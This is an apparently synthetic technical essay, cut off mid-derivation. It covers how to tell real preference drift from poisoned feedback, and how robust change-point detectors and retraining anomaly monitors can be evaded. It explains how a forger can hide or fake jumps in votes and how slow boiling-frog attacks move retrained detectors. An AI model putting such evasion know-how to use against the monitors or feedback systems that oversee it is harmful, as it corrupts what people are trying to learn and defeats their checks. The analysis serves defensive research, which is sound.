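# Telling genuine preference drift apart from adversarial manipulation of feedback

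## Two explanations for one change in the feedback

Many computer systems learn what people want from *feedback*, such as ratings, votes, or choices between two options. A film service learns from star ratings, and a chat assistant learns from users who pick the better of two answers. When feedback changes because what people want has changed, the change is *preference drift*, and the system should follow it. *Manipulation* is feedback that someone supplies or alters to steer the system, for example through fake accounts, paid raters or altered records, and that does not report a preference the system should serve. The system should ignore it. Both reach the system in the same form, as a change in the feedback it receives.

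Machine learning has a large literature on genuine change in data under the name *concept drift*, meaning any change over time in the distribution behind a data stream. The usual tools are drift detectors, which raise an alarm when recent data differ enough from older data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) pointed out that the detectors of the time measured the size of a difference but not its origin, so fake drift triggered them just as real drift did. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026), most definitions of concept drift likewise describe a changed distribution without specifying which part of the process behind the data has changed. In tests on classifiers for networks of connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found that a standard detector's alarms sometimes coincided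 with poisoned data, but only in a small share of cases.

### One count of votes, three histories

Suppose a chat assistant shows people two answers, A and B, to the same question. For months, A has received 60% of the votes. This week, A gets 480 of 1,000 votes, or 48%.

Perhaps people changed their minds. All 1,000 votes are genuine, 48% of people now prefer A, and the assistant should start giving answer B.

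Perhaps nobody's preference changed. In that case, 800 votes are genuine and split in the same proportion as before, 480 for A and 320 for B, and someone used a script to add 200 votes for B. The total is again 480 to 520, but the assistant should keep giving answer A.

Alternatively, opinion may have moved much further than the votes show. If only 280 of 800 genuine voters (35%) still like A, and a friend of A has added 200 votes to hide the fall, the count is again 480 to 520.

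The votes alone cannot show whether preferences really shifted or an attacker forged some of the feedback. If each vote independently has a 20% chance of being forged, every possible sequence of As and Bs is exactly as likely under the attack as under the equivalent real shift. A detector that uses only the votes and catches 90% of such attacks will therefore also label 90% of the equivalent real shifts as attacks.

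A forger can copy the timing too. In *sudden drift*, as Korycki and Krawczyk write it, the data come from an old distribution $D_0$ until some moment and from a new one, $D_1$, afterwards; a forger imitates this by starting all at once. In *gradual drift* the distribution at time $t$ is

$$(1-\alpha_t)D_0+\alpha_t D_1,$$

with $\alpha_t$ climbing from 0 to 1. (They separate this blend, which they call incremental, from a drift in which old and new alternate, the new one more and more often. For independent yes-or-no votes the two give each vote the same chances, so one name will do.) A forger whose share of the votes climbs steadily from nothing to 20% produces the same slide from 60% to 48% that a gradual change of opinion would. Recurring drift, the return of an earlier state, which the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists alongside these, is what an attack looks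 like when it stops.

The equation for gradual drift has the same form as the standard model of contaminated data, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. His model is $(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon H$, where $F$ is the genuine distribution and $H$ the forged one.

### The range of true rates

Write $p$ for the share of genuine voters who prefer A, $\varepsilon$ for the share of votes that are forged, and $h$ for the share of forged votes that go to A. The observed rate is $q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon h$. The forger may pick any $h$ from 0 to 1, so

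$$(1-\varepsilon)p \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon .$$

With $p$ at 60% and $\varepsilon$ at 20%, the observed rate can land anywhere from 48% to 68%. Solving the same inequalities for $p$ gives the true rates that could lie behind an observed one:

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\varepsilon},$$

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. For $q$ at 48% the range runs from 35% to 60%. This is the *identified set*: all the true preferences that are consistent with the observed feedback under the stated assumptions. The idea comes from econometrics, where Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes it as the set of observationally equivalent values. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, give the formula for yes-or-no survey answers and credit it to Horowitz and Manski (1995). Knowing that *at most* 20%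 of the votes are forged, and not exactly 20%, changes nothing: anything a forger can do with a smaller share is also possible with a larger one, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove in general.

Two candidate true rates, $p_1<p_2$, can produce the same observed rate whenever the lowest observed rate possible under $p_2$, $(1-\varepsilon)p_2$, is no higher than the highest possible under $p_1$, $(1-\varepsilon)p_1+\varepsilon$. This happens when $p_2-p_1\le\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. An observer can therefore always tell two true rates apart only if they differ by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 25 percentage points when $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

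| Largest share of forged votes (ε) | True rates that fit an observed 48% | Gap that two true rates must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 46% to 50% | 4 points |
| 10% | 42% to 53% | 11 points |
| 20% | 35% to 60% | 25 points |
| 30% | 26% to 69% | 43 points |
| 50% | 0% to 96% | 100 points |

Collecting more votes reduces the sampling error but not the 25 points, which would remain even if everyone on earth voted. The sampling error on 48% is about three points either way with 1,000 votes and about a third of a point with 100,000. Chen and colleagues prove the general version, in which the distance between two distributions replaces $p_2-p_1$ and sets a minimum error for every estimator. For a yes-or-no vote, that distance is the difference between the two rates. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. It still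 lists as future work the problem of ranking from pairwise comparisons when every comparison of some items is corrupted.

The 4% and 20% rows of the table matter most for the assistant. Forging 4% of the votes is enough to leave open which answer the majority prefers, which is mainly what the assistant needs to know. At 20%, the votes no longer show that opinion has moved at all. Horowitz and Manski call this second threshold the identification breakdown point, a concept that *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) takes up; here it is $1-0.48/0.60$. Concluding that A has lost some support therefore requires being sure that forgers hold less than a fifth of the votes. Any observed rate is compatible with any $\varepsilon$, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ has to come from a source other than the votes. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026), which applies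 the same kind of bounds to medical-style trials, suggests experts and validation in past experiments.

So far we have generously assumed that the old 60% was accurate. If forgers may have held a fifth of the votes in earlier months as well, the true rate then was somewhere between 50% and 75%. Opinion may therefore have fallen by as much as 40 points, or risen by as much as 10, while the votes fell by 12.

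### Scores, budgets and regret

Real systems compare many options, and most of the theory gives each one a score. In the *Bradley–Terry model* the chance that A beats B depends on the difference in their scores through a logistic curve:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} .$$

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) writes the same preference probability as $c_A/(c_A+c_B)$, with weights $c=e^{s}$. A 60% preference for A corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, and a 48% preference to a gap of −0.08. The identified set of 35% to 60% corresponds to gaps from −0.62 to 0.41.

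Theorists limit the attacker in two ways, and the difference between them matters a good deal. The *contamination fraction* caps the share of feedback that may be forged at any one time: $\varepsilon_t\le\varepsilon$ for every $t$. It renews every round, so 20% of 1,000 votes a week means 200 forged votes every week for ever. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, let the forged distribution differ at each moment, and they require $\varepsilon<1/2$; the last row of the table shows why. The *corruption budget* caps the total over the whole run. With $c_t=1$ when the attacker corrupts round $t$ and 0 otherwise,

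$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\le C,$$

which is the form that Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, use. Once the attacker has spent it, it is gone. A budget of 2,000 pays for ten weeks at 200 votes a week.

Genuine change has a budget of its own. The *variation budget* caps the total distance that true preferences may travel:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}|p_t-p_{t-1}|\le V .$$

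A fall from 60% to 48% uses up 0.12 of the allowed total change, and the same fall followed by a full recovery uses up 0.24. Speed doesn't affect the total, so a 12-point change counts the same whether it happens overnight or over a year.

The usual yardstick for a learner is *regret*, the value it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Di and colleagues study *dueling bandits*, learning problems in which the learner repeatedly offers two options and sees only which one the person prefers. If it offers $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round $t$, and $a^*$ is the best option, then

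$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,2s(a^*)-s(a_t)-s(b_t)\,\big].$$

*Dynamic regret* replaces $s$ and $a^*$ with $s_t$ and $a^*_t$, the scores and the best option at time $t$. Suppose A scores higher than B for most of a long run, and B scores higher only near the end. A learner that always offers A has no regret against the best single choice for the whole run, but its dynamic regret starts to grow when B overtakes A.

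In the example, an assistant that stays with A after a real shift to 48% loses 0.16 a round. If it switches to B because of forged votes while the true rate is still 60%, it loses 0.81. But the true rate may be 35%, in which case staying with A loses 1.24. Which mistake is worse depends on where the true rate lies in the identified set, and a learner that must guard against both accepts some loss from each.

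### What the attacker knows

A forger who can only add votes needs to know very little, roughly how popular A is. Li and Yu allow for one who knows the whole process behind the honest data and designs the forged data to invent a change or to cancel a real one. (They work with numerical measurements, where a jump below a certain size, which grows with $\varepsilon$, can likewise disappear completely.)

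An attacker inside the pipeline who can read votes and choose which to overwrite can shift the result more with each forged vote. If 200 forged votes for B replace votes at random, some replace votes that were already for B. If all 200 replace votes for A, they can lower A's share from a true 68% to 48%. For errors that may depend on the true answer, Manski and Molinari give the range $q\pm\varepsilon$, so an observed 48% is consistent with a true share from 28% to 68%. The *strong* adversary of Di and colleagues can target votes like this because it sees the two options and the person's true choice before deciding whether to flip the label, whereas a weak adversary must decide without that information.

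Keeping votes secret from an attacker adds little protection in principle. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an *adaptive* attacker, who inspects the whole sample before corrupting it, with an *oblivious* one, who commits beforehand to a rule such as "turn this share of A votes into B votes". They prove that any method that withstands the oblivious attacker can withstand the adaptive one if it collects a larger sample and runs on a random part of it. This is hard to apply in practice because the proven bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so 1,000 votes become roughly a trillion. The theorem also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches a learner for months and reacts to its choices while opinion is changing.

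### Assumptions that could break the tie

Something from outside the votes has to rule out part of the identified set. The candidates fall into four kinds.

A smaller limit $\varepsilon$ on the attacker narrows the range directly. If the attacker's total forgery is also capped, how long the change lasts helps distinguish the two explanations. For example, if the attacker can forge feedback for at most ten weeks and A is still at 48% in the twentieth week, opinion has moved.

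If true preferences never move by more than a point a week, a fall of twelve points in one week cannot all be genuine drift. But a patient manipulator who knows this limit will stay within it by lowering the rate a point a week.

Rater diversity helps tell the two explanations apart by showing whether groups of raters changed in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 voters come in equal numbers from two camps that usually disagree but happen to like A equally, and all 200 forged votes come from accounts in one camp. A's rate falls to 36% in that camp and stays at 60% in the other, whereas a general change in preference would have lowered it to 48% in both. This test fails if the forger can pass for a member of either camp, and it mistakes a real change for manipulation if only one camp has changed its mind.

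*Side information* is anything beyond the feedback values that bears on whether they are genuine. It includes *provenance*, a record of who or what produced the feedback, when and by what route, and a *trusted sample*, a small set of feedback known to come from the people the system should serve. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives each data point its own probability of corruption and notes that past performance often yields an upper limit on it. Suppose at most 5% of votes from long-standing accounts are forged, and those accounts also show 48% for A. Their genuine support for A must then be between 45% and 51%. This rules out the old 60%, at least for the owners of long-standing accounts, whose taste may differ from everyone else's. A variable can help even if it gives no information about any single vote. In *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models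 with Misreported Outcomes* (2024), an outside variable that moves the reported rate over a wide range tightens the bounds on misreporting, and if the reported rate goes all the way from 0 to 1, there was no misreporting. This assumes that misreporting stays the same as the variable changes, which is plausible for absent-minded survey respondents but much less so for someone trying to manipulate the result.

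### Whose preferences count

Whether a change in feedback is "genuine" is partly a judgement, so a complete record of events would not fully settle it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists "personal prejudices, agendas" among the reasons why people deliberately give wrong labels. That makes sense for the paper's example of annotators who teach a system to moderate hate speech, since their job is to apply someone else's standard. On a film service, however, a rating should report the viewer's personal prejudices.

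The mix of voters can also change. Suppose 70% of one type of user and 30% of another prefer A. When the first type casts three quarters of the votes, A gets 60%; when its share drops to 45%, A gets 48%. Nobody has changed their mind or cheated. Whether the assistant should follow this change depends on whether it is meant to serve whoever votes or a fixed population.

An organised campaign combines the two difficulties, and the game store Steam has had to rule on such campaigns in its user reviews. Suppose the 200 extra votes for B came from members of a fan forum who answered a call to vote. Provenance would show 200 real people with one account each, all of whom do prefer B. The true rate is 48% if their votes are counted and 60% if they are not.

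## Finding a jump in a stream that is partly forged

A limit on the forged share of feedback is the simplest assumption that might let us tell genuine drift from manipulation. Li and Yu worked out how much this limit helps when the truth changes abruptly. In their model, the average of the honest readings is constant between jumps. Slow shifts need other tools. As in Huber's model, the forger supplies at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings, but may forge them differently at every step.

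Earlier robust methods mostly assumed isolated outliers, or noise that behaves the same way throughout, as noise from a faulty sensor might. A forger who can vary the forgeries at will can do three kinds of damage.

A forger can hide a real jump by shifting the forged readings in the opposite direction, so that the overall average stays level. A forger can also create a false jump by switching the direction of the forged readings partway through the stream. In one of Li and Yu's simulations, the honest readings centre on 0 throughout, while the forged tenth sit at −3 in the first half and +3 in the second, which moves the overall average from −0.3 to +0.3. The forger can also make a real jump harder to date by supplying readings that match the new level before the jump or the old level after it.

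### The smallest jump that anyone can find

Write $\kappa$ for the size of the smallest jump, $\sigma$ for the largest standard deviation the honest readings may have, $L$ for the shortest stretch between jumps and $n$ for the number of readings. Li and Yu prove that no method is guaranteed to find the jumps when

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\max\{\varepsilon,\ \log(n)/L\}} ,$$

where $\lesssim$ means "smaller than, up to a constant factor".

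The term $\log(n)/L$ is present even in a clean stream. An average of $L$ readings varies by about $\sigma/\sqrt L$, and the logarithm enters because the jump could be at any of $n$ places, so random variation is more likely to look like a jump somewhere. The other term comes from the forger, who can shift an average by an amount on the order of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, and this shift does not shrink as readings accumulate.

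The larger of the two terms, $\log(n)/L$ and $\varepsilon$, determines how hard the problem is. With 100,000 readings and jumps at least 1,000 readings apart, $\log(n)/L$ is about 1.2%. A forger who controls 0.1% of the readings then leaves the difficulty at the same order as in a clean stream. If the forger controls 20%, only $\varepsilon$ matters. Longer stretches between jumps help only until $L$ reaches roughly $\log(n)/\varepsilon$, which is 58 readings at 20%, up to a constant factor.

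The proof shows why by building two histories that produce identical data. Suppose the readings are tips that users leave for an assistant's answers, and a forger controls 10% of the records. At first no honest user tips, and the forger enters a $10 tip in every forged record. Later one honest user in ten starts to tip $10, and the forger copies this pattern by entering $10 in only one forged record in ten. The average honest tip has jumped from $0 to $1, but a tenth of all records show $10 and the rest show $0 throughout.

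Now let the jump fall in the first quarter of one history and in the last quarter of another. The records have the same distribution in both histories, so any method gives each answer with the same probability in both. The correct dates are at least $n/2$ apart, so the method is wrong by at least $n/4$ on average in one of the two histories. More records would not help, because they would also have the same distribution in both.

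In this example the jump is a third of the standard deviation, which is 3 dollars once some users tip. A forger who places readings both above and below the honest ones can do better. Li and Yu put their limit at $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ standard deviations, or 0.63 for a forged share of 10%.

Blurring the date of the jump is a weaker attack. If the jump is large enough to find, the unavoidable dating error is of order $\sigma^2/\kappa^2$ readings, the same as in a clean stream, unless $\varepsilon$ is close to one half. This assumes that the forgeries are spread through the stream, which a forger may well not do.

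### Comparing robust averages in neighbouring windows

Li and Yu's algorithm, ARC ("adversarially robust change point detection"), compares the data just before each point in the stream with the data just after it.

1. At each point, take the $2h$ readings before it and the $2h$ readings after it.
2. Split each set at random into two halves. In one half, find the shortest interval that holds a share of about $1-2\varepsilon$ of the readings (slightly less, to allow for sampling error). Then average those readings of the other half that lie inside the interval.
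3. Record the absolute difference between the "before" average and the "after" average.
4. Keep only the points where this difference is the largest within $4h$ readings on either side.
5. Among these, report the points where the difference exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, which is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ when contamination dominates.

Step 2 provides most of the protection against forged readings. Honest readings cluster, so the shortest interval that holds most of the data must overlap the cluster. The average therefore excludes forged readings far from the cluster, and those close to it can't move the average far. The interval holds a share $1-2\varepsilon$ of the data, not $1-\varepsilon$, because it may also have to leave out some extreme honest readings.

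If the jumps exceed the boundary by a large enough constant factor and are more than $8h$ readings apart, ARC finds the right number of them with high probability and locates each to within $2h$ readings. If there are no jumps, it reports none with high probability.

The weakness is that the user must supply $\varepsilon$, because both the interval and the threshold depend on it. Li and Yu also offer an automatic variant, aARC, that picks $\varepsilon$ from the data. It computes the robust average of a training stretch under 201 candidate values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 25%, then compares the averages in a tournament. Each match centers a bell curve on each average and checks which curve better predicts how many readings lie on either side of the midpoint between the two averages. aARC adopts the $\varepsilon$ that produced the average with the fewest losses.

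The extra information here is the assumption that honest readings follow a bell curve of known width. The theory behind the tournament also assumes that the forger keeps to one distribution during the training stretch, an assumption the rest of the model does not make. The convenience also reduces accuracy on clean data. In 100 simulated streams with no forgery and no jump, aARC correctly reported no jump in 77, while ARC, given the true $\varepsilon$ of zero, did so in all 100.

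The other simulations show that ARC is the safer choice against invented jumps but can miss small real ones that a less cautious method finds. When forged readings switched from −3 to +3, as described above, ARC correctly reported no jump in 83 of 100 streams, while a rival test that uses only the order of the readings, not their size, reported false jumps in every one. When the forger instead hid a real jump of 0.6 standard deviations, just below the limit of 0.63, the rival found exactly one jump in 91 streams and ARC in only 36. The rival could succeed below the limit because the limit applies to the worst possible attack, which this one evidently wasn't. When the real jump was 0.66, ARC found exactly one jump in 93 streams.

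### Beijing's air

Li and Yu demonstrated aARC on real data, using the daily average of fine-particle pollution in Beijing from April 2017 to February 2021. On the original data, aARC and two earlier robust methods each found two jumps. Li and Yu then forged part of the record by setting 100 randomly chosen days among the first 1,000 to one high value, and 50 of the roughly 400 remaining days to one low value. This created a false drop in January 2020.

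Both earlier methods missed the two original jumps and reported the false one instead. aARC usually still reported the original pair.

This is only the usual answer, because the random split in step 2 makes the result vary from run to run. Over 1,000 runs on the forged data, aARC reported just the original two jumps 753 times, added the false one 126 times, and found only one of the originals 86 times. A user who ran it once would have had about a one-in-four chance of a wrong answer, even though the forger had altered only about a tenth of the days and had chosen them blindly. Here too, "wrong" means different from the answer on the untouched data, since nobody knows how many jumps Beijing's air really made.

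### Raising the alarm as readings arrive

ARC analyzes a finished record. A system that learns from feedback has to decide while the feedback is still coming in, so it needs to know how long to wait after a real jump before it can safely react. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a single jump under the same kind of contamination. Its procedure compares the earliest readings with the latest ones over many window lengths, using medians for short windows and the robust average from ARC for longer ones. It keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level $\alpha$ and aims for the shortest possible delay.

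The answer depends on the size of the jump (measured in units of the honest readings' spread), the number of readings $\Delta$ before the jump, and how often honest readings take extreme values. Tang and colleagues describe the extremes by assuming a bound on the average of $|Y-\text{mean}|^v$ for some power $v\ge2$. A larger $v$ means lighter tails, so fewer honest readings are extreme.

| Size of the jump κ | Readings needed after the jump (order of magnitude) | What limits detection |
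|---|---|---|
| below $\varepsilon^{1-1/v}$ or below $\Delta^{-1/2}$ | no guarantee at any length | the forger can hide the jump, or it came too early |
| from there up to about 1 | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)\,/\,\kappa^2$ | ordinary noise |
| from about 1 to $\varepsilon^{-1/v}$ | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)\,/\,(v\log\kappa)$ | extreme honest readings |
| above $\varepsilon^{-1/v}$ | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)\,/\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | the forged share |

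A jump can come too early to detect, because the detector needs enough earlier readings for comparison. Where ordinary noise is the limit, the delay follows the usual rule for clean data, and a jump half the size takes four times as long to detect. Once the jump exceeds the noise, extra size helps much less, because the detector must still rule out that a few surprising readings are honest but extreme. Halving the delay then requires a jump of size $\kappa$ to grow to $\kappa^2$.

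For enormous jumps the size makes no difference at all. Every new reading is then plainly unlike the old ones, and the only question is whether the forger wrote them all. The chance that $k$ readings in a row are forged is at most $\varepsilon^k$, so the detector must wait until $\varepsilon^k$ falls below the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. For a forged share of 20% and a tolerance of 1%, a single such check takes three readings. (A detector that checks repeatedly needs more, hence the $\Delta$ in the formula.)

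The limit on how large a jump a forger can hide depends strongly on the tails of the honest readings. If only the variance is bounded, $v=2$ and the limit is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as in Li and Yu's result. It falls to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ when $v=4$, and to $\varepsilon$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the tails are exponentially thin. With 1% of the readings forged, the limits are 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms. The tails matter because, as in the tipping example, a forger can hide a jump that comes from a few users leaving large tips by forging a few tips like them. If every honest user had tipped a dollar more, a forger with a tenth of the records could not have hidden the jump.

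In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the delay fell quickly as the jump grew and then levelled off, as predicted. These simulations provide little evidence about attackers, though, because the forged tenth of the readings was not designed to hide the jump. It came from the same wide bell curve, centred on zero, before and after the jump. The detector therefore began to notice jumps at a few hundredths of a standard deviation, while a determined forger could conceal much larger ones.

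Like ARC, the procedure needs $\varepsilon$ as an input. A user who doesn't know it can enter a cautious upper limit, but this raises the thresholds and delays detection. Tang and colleagues suggest running the estimators over a range of candidate values and keeping an estimate on which their error ranges agree, but they largely leave open how to extend this to detection.

### Yes-or-no votes

Votes are the extreme case of light tails, since every reading lies between 0 and 1. A forger can therefore completely hide only a jump of order $\varepsilon$, which matches the gap of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ found for votes using the identified set. The lower half of the delay table hardly applies, because a jump larger than the noise would require something like a swing from almost everyone voting for A to almost everyone voting for B.

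Robust averaging doesn't help here, because a forged vote for B looks exactly like a genuine one, so there are no outliers to remove. It can also exaggerate a change in the votes. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 20% and A's share falls from 65% to 55%. ARC averages the votes in the shortest interval that holds about 60% of them. When A has 65%, that interval is the single value "A", so the robust average is 100%. When A has 55%, the interval has to cover both values, so the average is 55%, and the 10-point fall registers as a fall of 45 points.

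The plain share of votes works better if the threshold is right. If true opinion does not change, the forger can move the observed share only within a band $\varepsilon$ wide. A detector can therefore compare the shares in neighbouring windows and report a jump only when they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ plus sampling error.

For the assistant whose answer A fell from 60% to 48%, a forger who was active all along and changed sides could explain the whole fall with 12% of the votes. If true support is steady at 54.5%, forging 12% of the votes for A gives 60%, and forging 12% for B gives 48%. When the old 60% was known to be accurate, the forger needed 20% of the votes.

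A forger can also obscure a real jump. If the jump is somewhat too large to hide, the forger can push against it both before and after, leaving a visible change small enough for forgery alone to have produced. A real jump is certain to become distinguishable from forgery eventually only if it exceeds $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, twice the size that a forger can hide. This threshold is 50 points when the forger has 20% of the votes and about 8 points when the forger has 4%.

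Detecting a jump can take a long time. In a clean stream, windows of about 560 votes each are enough to detect a 12-point jump with a margin of two standard errors against both false alarms and misses. If a forger with 4% of the votes opposes the jump, the visible change shrinks to 7.5 points, only 3.5 above the alarm threshold, and the same margins require about 6,500 votes in each window. The delay formulas leave out constant factors, which account for most of the delay close to the threshold.

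### How much honesty, and when

Everything so far assumes that at every moment most readings are honest. If forgers cast half the votes, opinion could jump from one extreme to the other without changing the recorded vote totals, as the identified set for votes implied.

The guarantees require much more than a bare majority of honest readings. In ARC's proof, the shortest interval must overlap the one containing the honest cluster, which is certain only if each holds more than half the readings. Each holds a share of roughly $1-2\varepsilon$, so the forged share $\varepsilon$ must stay below a quarter. Tang and colleagues prove their guarantees only for forged shares below 9%.

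A condition that must hold at every moment is stronger than one that must hold on average, and it is easier to violate on a real platform. Suppose a script casts 20 votes an hour, day and night. The forged share is 20% during the day, when 80 genuine votes arrive per hour, but two thirds at night, when only 10 do.

An attacker with a fixed corruption budget also has good reason to concentrate it. Suppose a system receives 1,000 votes a week for 100 weeks, and 4,000 of them are forged. If the forged votes are spread evenly, they make up 4% of each week's votes, which the detector can handle, but if they are packed into five weeks, they make up 80% of the votes in those weeks. Li and Yu acknowledge that their model excludes such clusters. They note that a solid block of $\varepsilon n$ forged readings next to a real jump moves the jump's apparent date by $\varepsilon n$ readings, which is four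 weeks in this example.

Wider windows give some protection, because the robust average depends on the share of forged votes in the whole window. In a 20-week window, the same 4,000 votes make up 20% of the total, which is below the 25% limit. But ARC would then date a jump only to within 20 weeks, and its guarantee would hold only if real jumps came more than 80 weeks apart.

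## Monitoring systems that retrain on data an attacker can slowly shift

Li and Yu's method requires the truth to stay constant between jumps. Many security monitors rest on the opposite assumption, that honest change is gradual and attacks are abrupt. Such a monitor learns what normal data look like, raises an alarm when new data differ too much, and periodically retrains on the data that raised no alarm. This lets the model adapt to slow change without training on sudden attacks. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) defend this retraining rule by arguing that "concept drift is a gradual phenomenon".

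The assumption can fail if honest change is sudden or if an attacker shifts the data slowly. Most of the evidence comes from computer networks and industrial plants, where researchers have spent years testing slow attacks.

### More traffic every week

In a *boiling frog* attack, the attacker shifts the training data a little further each time the model retrains. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, designed one against a detector for backbone networks, which carry internet traffic between large hubs. The attacker wants to launch a denial-of-service attack by sending a flood of traffic from one hub to another without setting off the alarm.

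The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which most of the variation in traffic occurs. It splits each set of measurements into two parts,

$$y(t)=y_n(t)+y_a(t),$$

where $y_n$ lies along those directions and $y_a$ is the remainder, and it raises an alarm when $\|y_a(t)\|^2$ exceeds a threshold. Before the attack, the attacker sends extra, erratic traffic, known as chaff, along the chosen route. Traffic on that route now varies more, so the retrained model treats variation there as normal, and less of the eventual flood ends up in $y_a$.

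The detector retrains every week on the previous week's data, excluding anything that raised an alarm. The attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. Each new model is trained on the chaff that the last one missed, so it lets more through.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gives the rates at which attacks escaped detection on Abilene, an American research backbone network with 12 hubs.

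| Chaff before the attack | Attacks that the detector missed |
|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| one week, 4% extra traffic | 8% |
| one week, 10% extra traffic | 24% |
| three weeks, rising by 5% a week | 50% |

The slower pace may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows. Three rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attacker probably also sent more chaff by the end. Knowing the network's traffic also helps an attacker. In the 2009 paper, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, evaded detection 38% of the time after one week with 10% extra traffic.

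In their 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated weeks of traffic with no drift from one week to the next. They had six months of real Abilene data, but it drifted so much that the detector performed inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker. They write that a learner cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. They also list flash crowds, which are sudden surges of real users, alongside attacks as causes of abnormal traffic, so legitimate change can also be abrupt.

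Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, measures variation with the *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance of a reading from the median, instead of the standard deviation. Suppose 100 readings are spread evenly between 95 and 105, and an attacker turns ten of them into bursts of 200. The standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 30, while the median absolute deviation, scaled to be comparable, rises from 3.7 to 4.1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the most variation by this measure and also sets the alarm threshold from medians. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting model and that the change barely reduced accuracy on clean data.

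The defence works because the bursts are a minority of the readings, and it does not depend on the speed of the attack. Li and Yu needed the same limit on the share of forged readings. An attacker who could send chaff most of the time would move the median as well.

### What a speed limit costs the attacker

If a learner accepts any shift of up to $v$ per step, an attacker can move it a distance $D$ in $D/v$ steps. Suppose the assistant from the first example accepts a week's votes only when A's share is within one point of the last share it accepted. A forger can then bring A down from 60% to 48% in 12 weeks without raising an alarm. But if opinion really falls to 48% overnight, every later week's share is 12 points away from the last accepted one, so the assistant discards all those votes and stays at 60% permanently.

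A gentler rule would move the assistant's estimate towards the observed share by at most one point a week. The assistant would then take 12 weeks to catch up with the real fall, and a forger would need the same 12 weeks to fake one.

Sampling error prevents the assistant from making $v$ very small. With 1,000 votes a week, two honest weeks differ by chance by up to 4.4 points about 95% of the time. A rule that accepts 95% of honest weeks must therefore allow a shift of 4.4 points a week, and the forger then needs only three weeks. With 100,000 votes a week, the limit can fall to 0.44 points, and the forger needs 28 weeks.

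A slower attack requires more forged votes. Ignoring sampling error, an attacker who lowers A by a point a week must forge 1/60 of the votes in the first week, 2/60 in the second, and so on up to 12/60. At 1,000 votes a week, that adds up to 1,300 forged votes, compared with 200 for making the whole change in a single week. If the limit were half a point a week, the total would be 2,500. A speed limit therefore helps against an attacker who can forge only a fixed number of votes. With only 1,000 forged votes, the attacker runs out after the tenth week, when A stands at 50%.

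Under the gentler rule, honest votes bring the estimate back up to 60%. Under the rule that discards distant data, the honest votes are now ten points away from the last accepted share, so the assistant rejects them and stays at 50% permanently, without any further forgery.

### What a limited share does to the distance

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does this kind of calculation for a very simple detector. The detector stores $n$ data points, computes their average (the centre), and accepts a new point if it lies within a radius $r$ of the centre. Each accepted point joins the stored data and shifts the centre slightly. The attacker's best choice is always a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to eventually accept.

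If the detector forgets an old point whenever it learns a new one, $i$ forged points move the centre by $i/n$ radii. If it forgets nothing, the centre moves by at most

$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

radii, because each new point counts for less as the store grows. Starting from 1,000 stored points, an attacker needs 5,000 forged points to move the forgetful detector by five radii, and about 147,000 for the one that remembers everything.

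Keeping all past data also slows a detector's adaptation to honest change. A detector that has averaged a year of data needs another year of data to get halfway to a new normal. Kloft and Laskov accept that this defeats the purpose of retraining. They also tried a compromise in which each new point replaces the most similar stored point, to keep the stored data varied. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of forged points, and with high-dimensional data it moved faster than under the plain rule.

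These figures suppose that the attacker supplies every new point. Kloft and Laskov next let the attacker supply only a share $\varepsilon$ (they call it $\nu$), while the honest points keep their old average. Write $D_i$ for the average displacement after $i$ new points, in radii. For the detector with a fixed memory, their update rule gives

$$D_{i+1}=D_i+\frac{1}{n}\big[\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)D_i\big].$$

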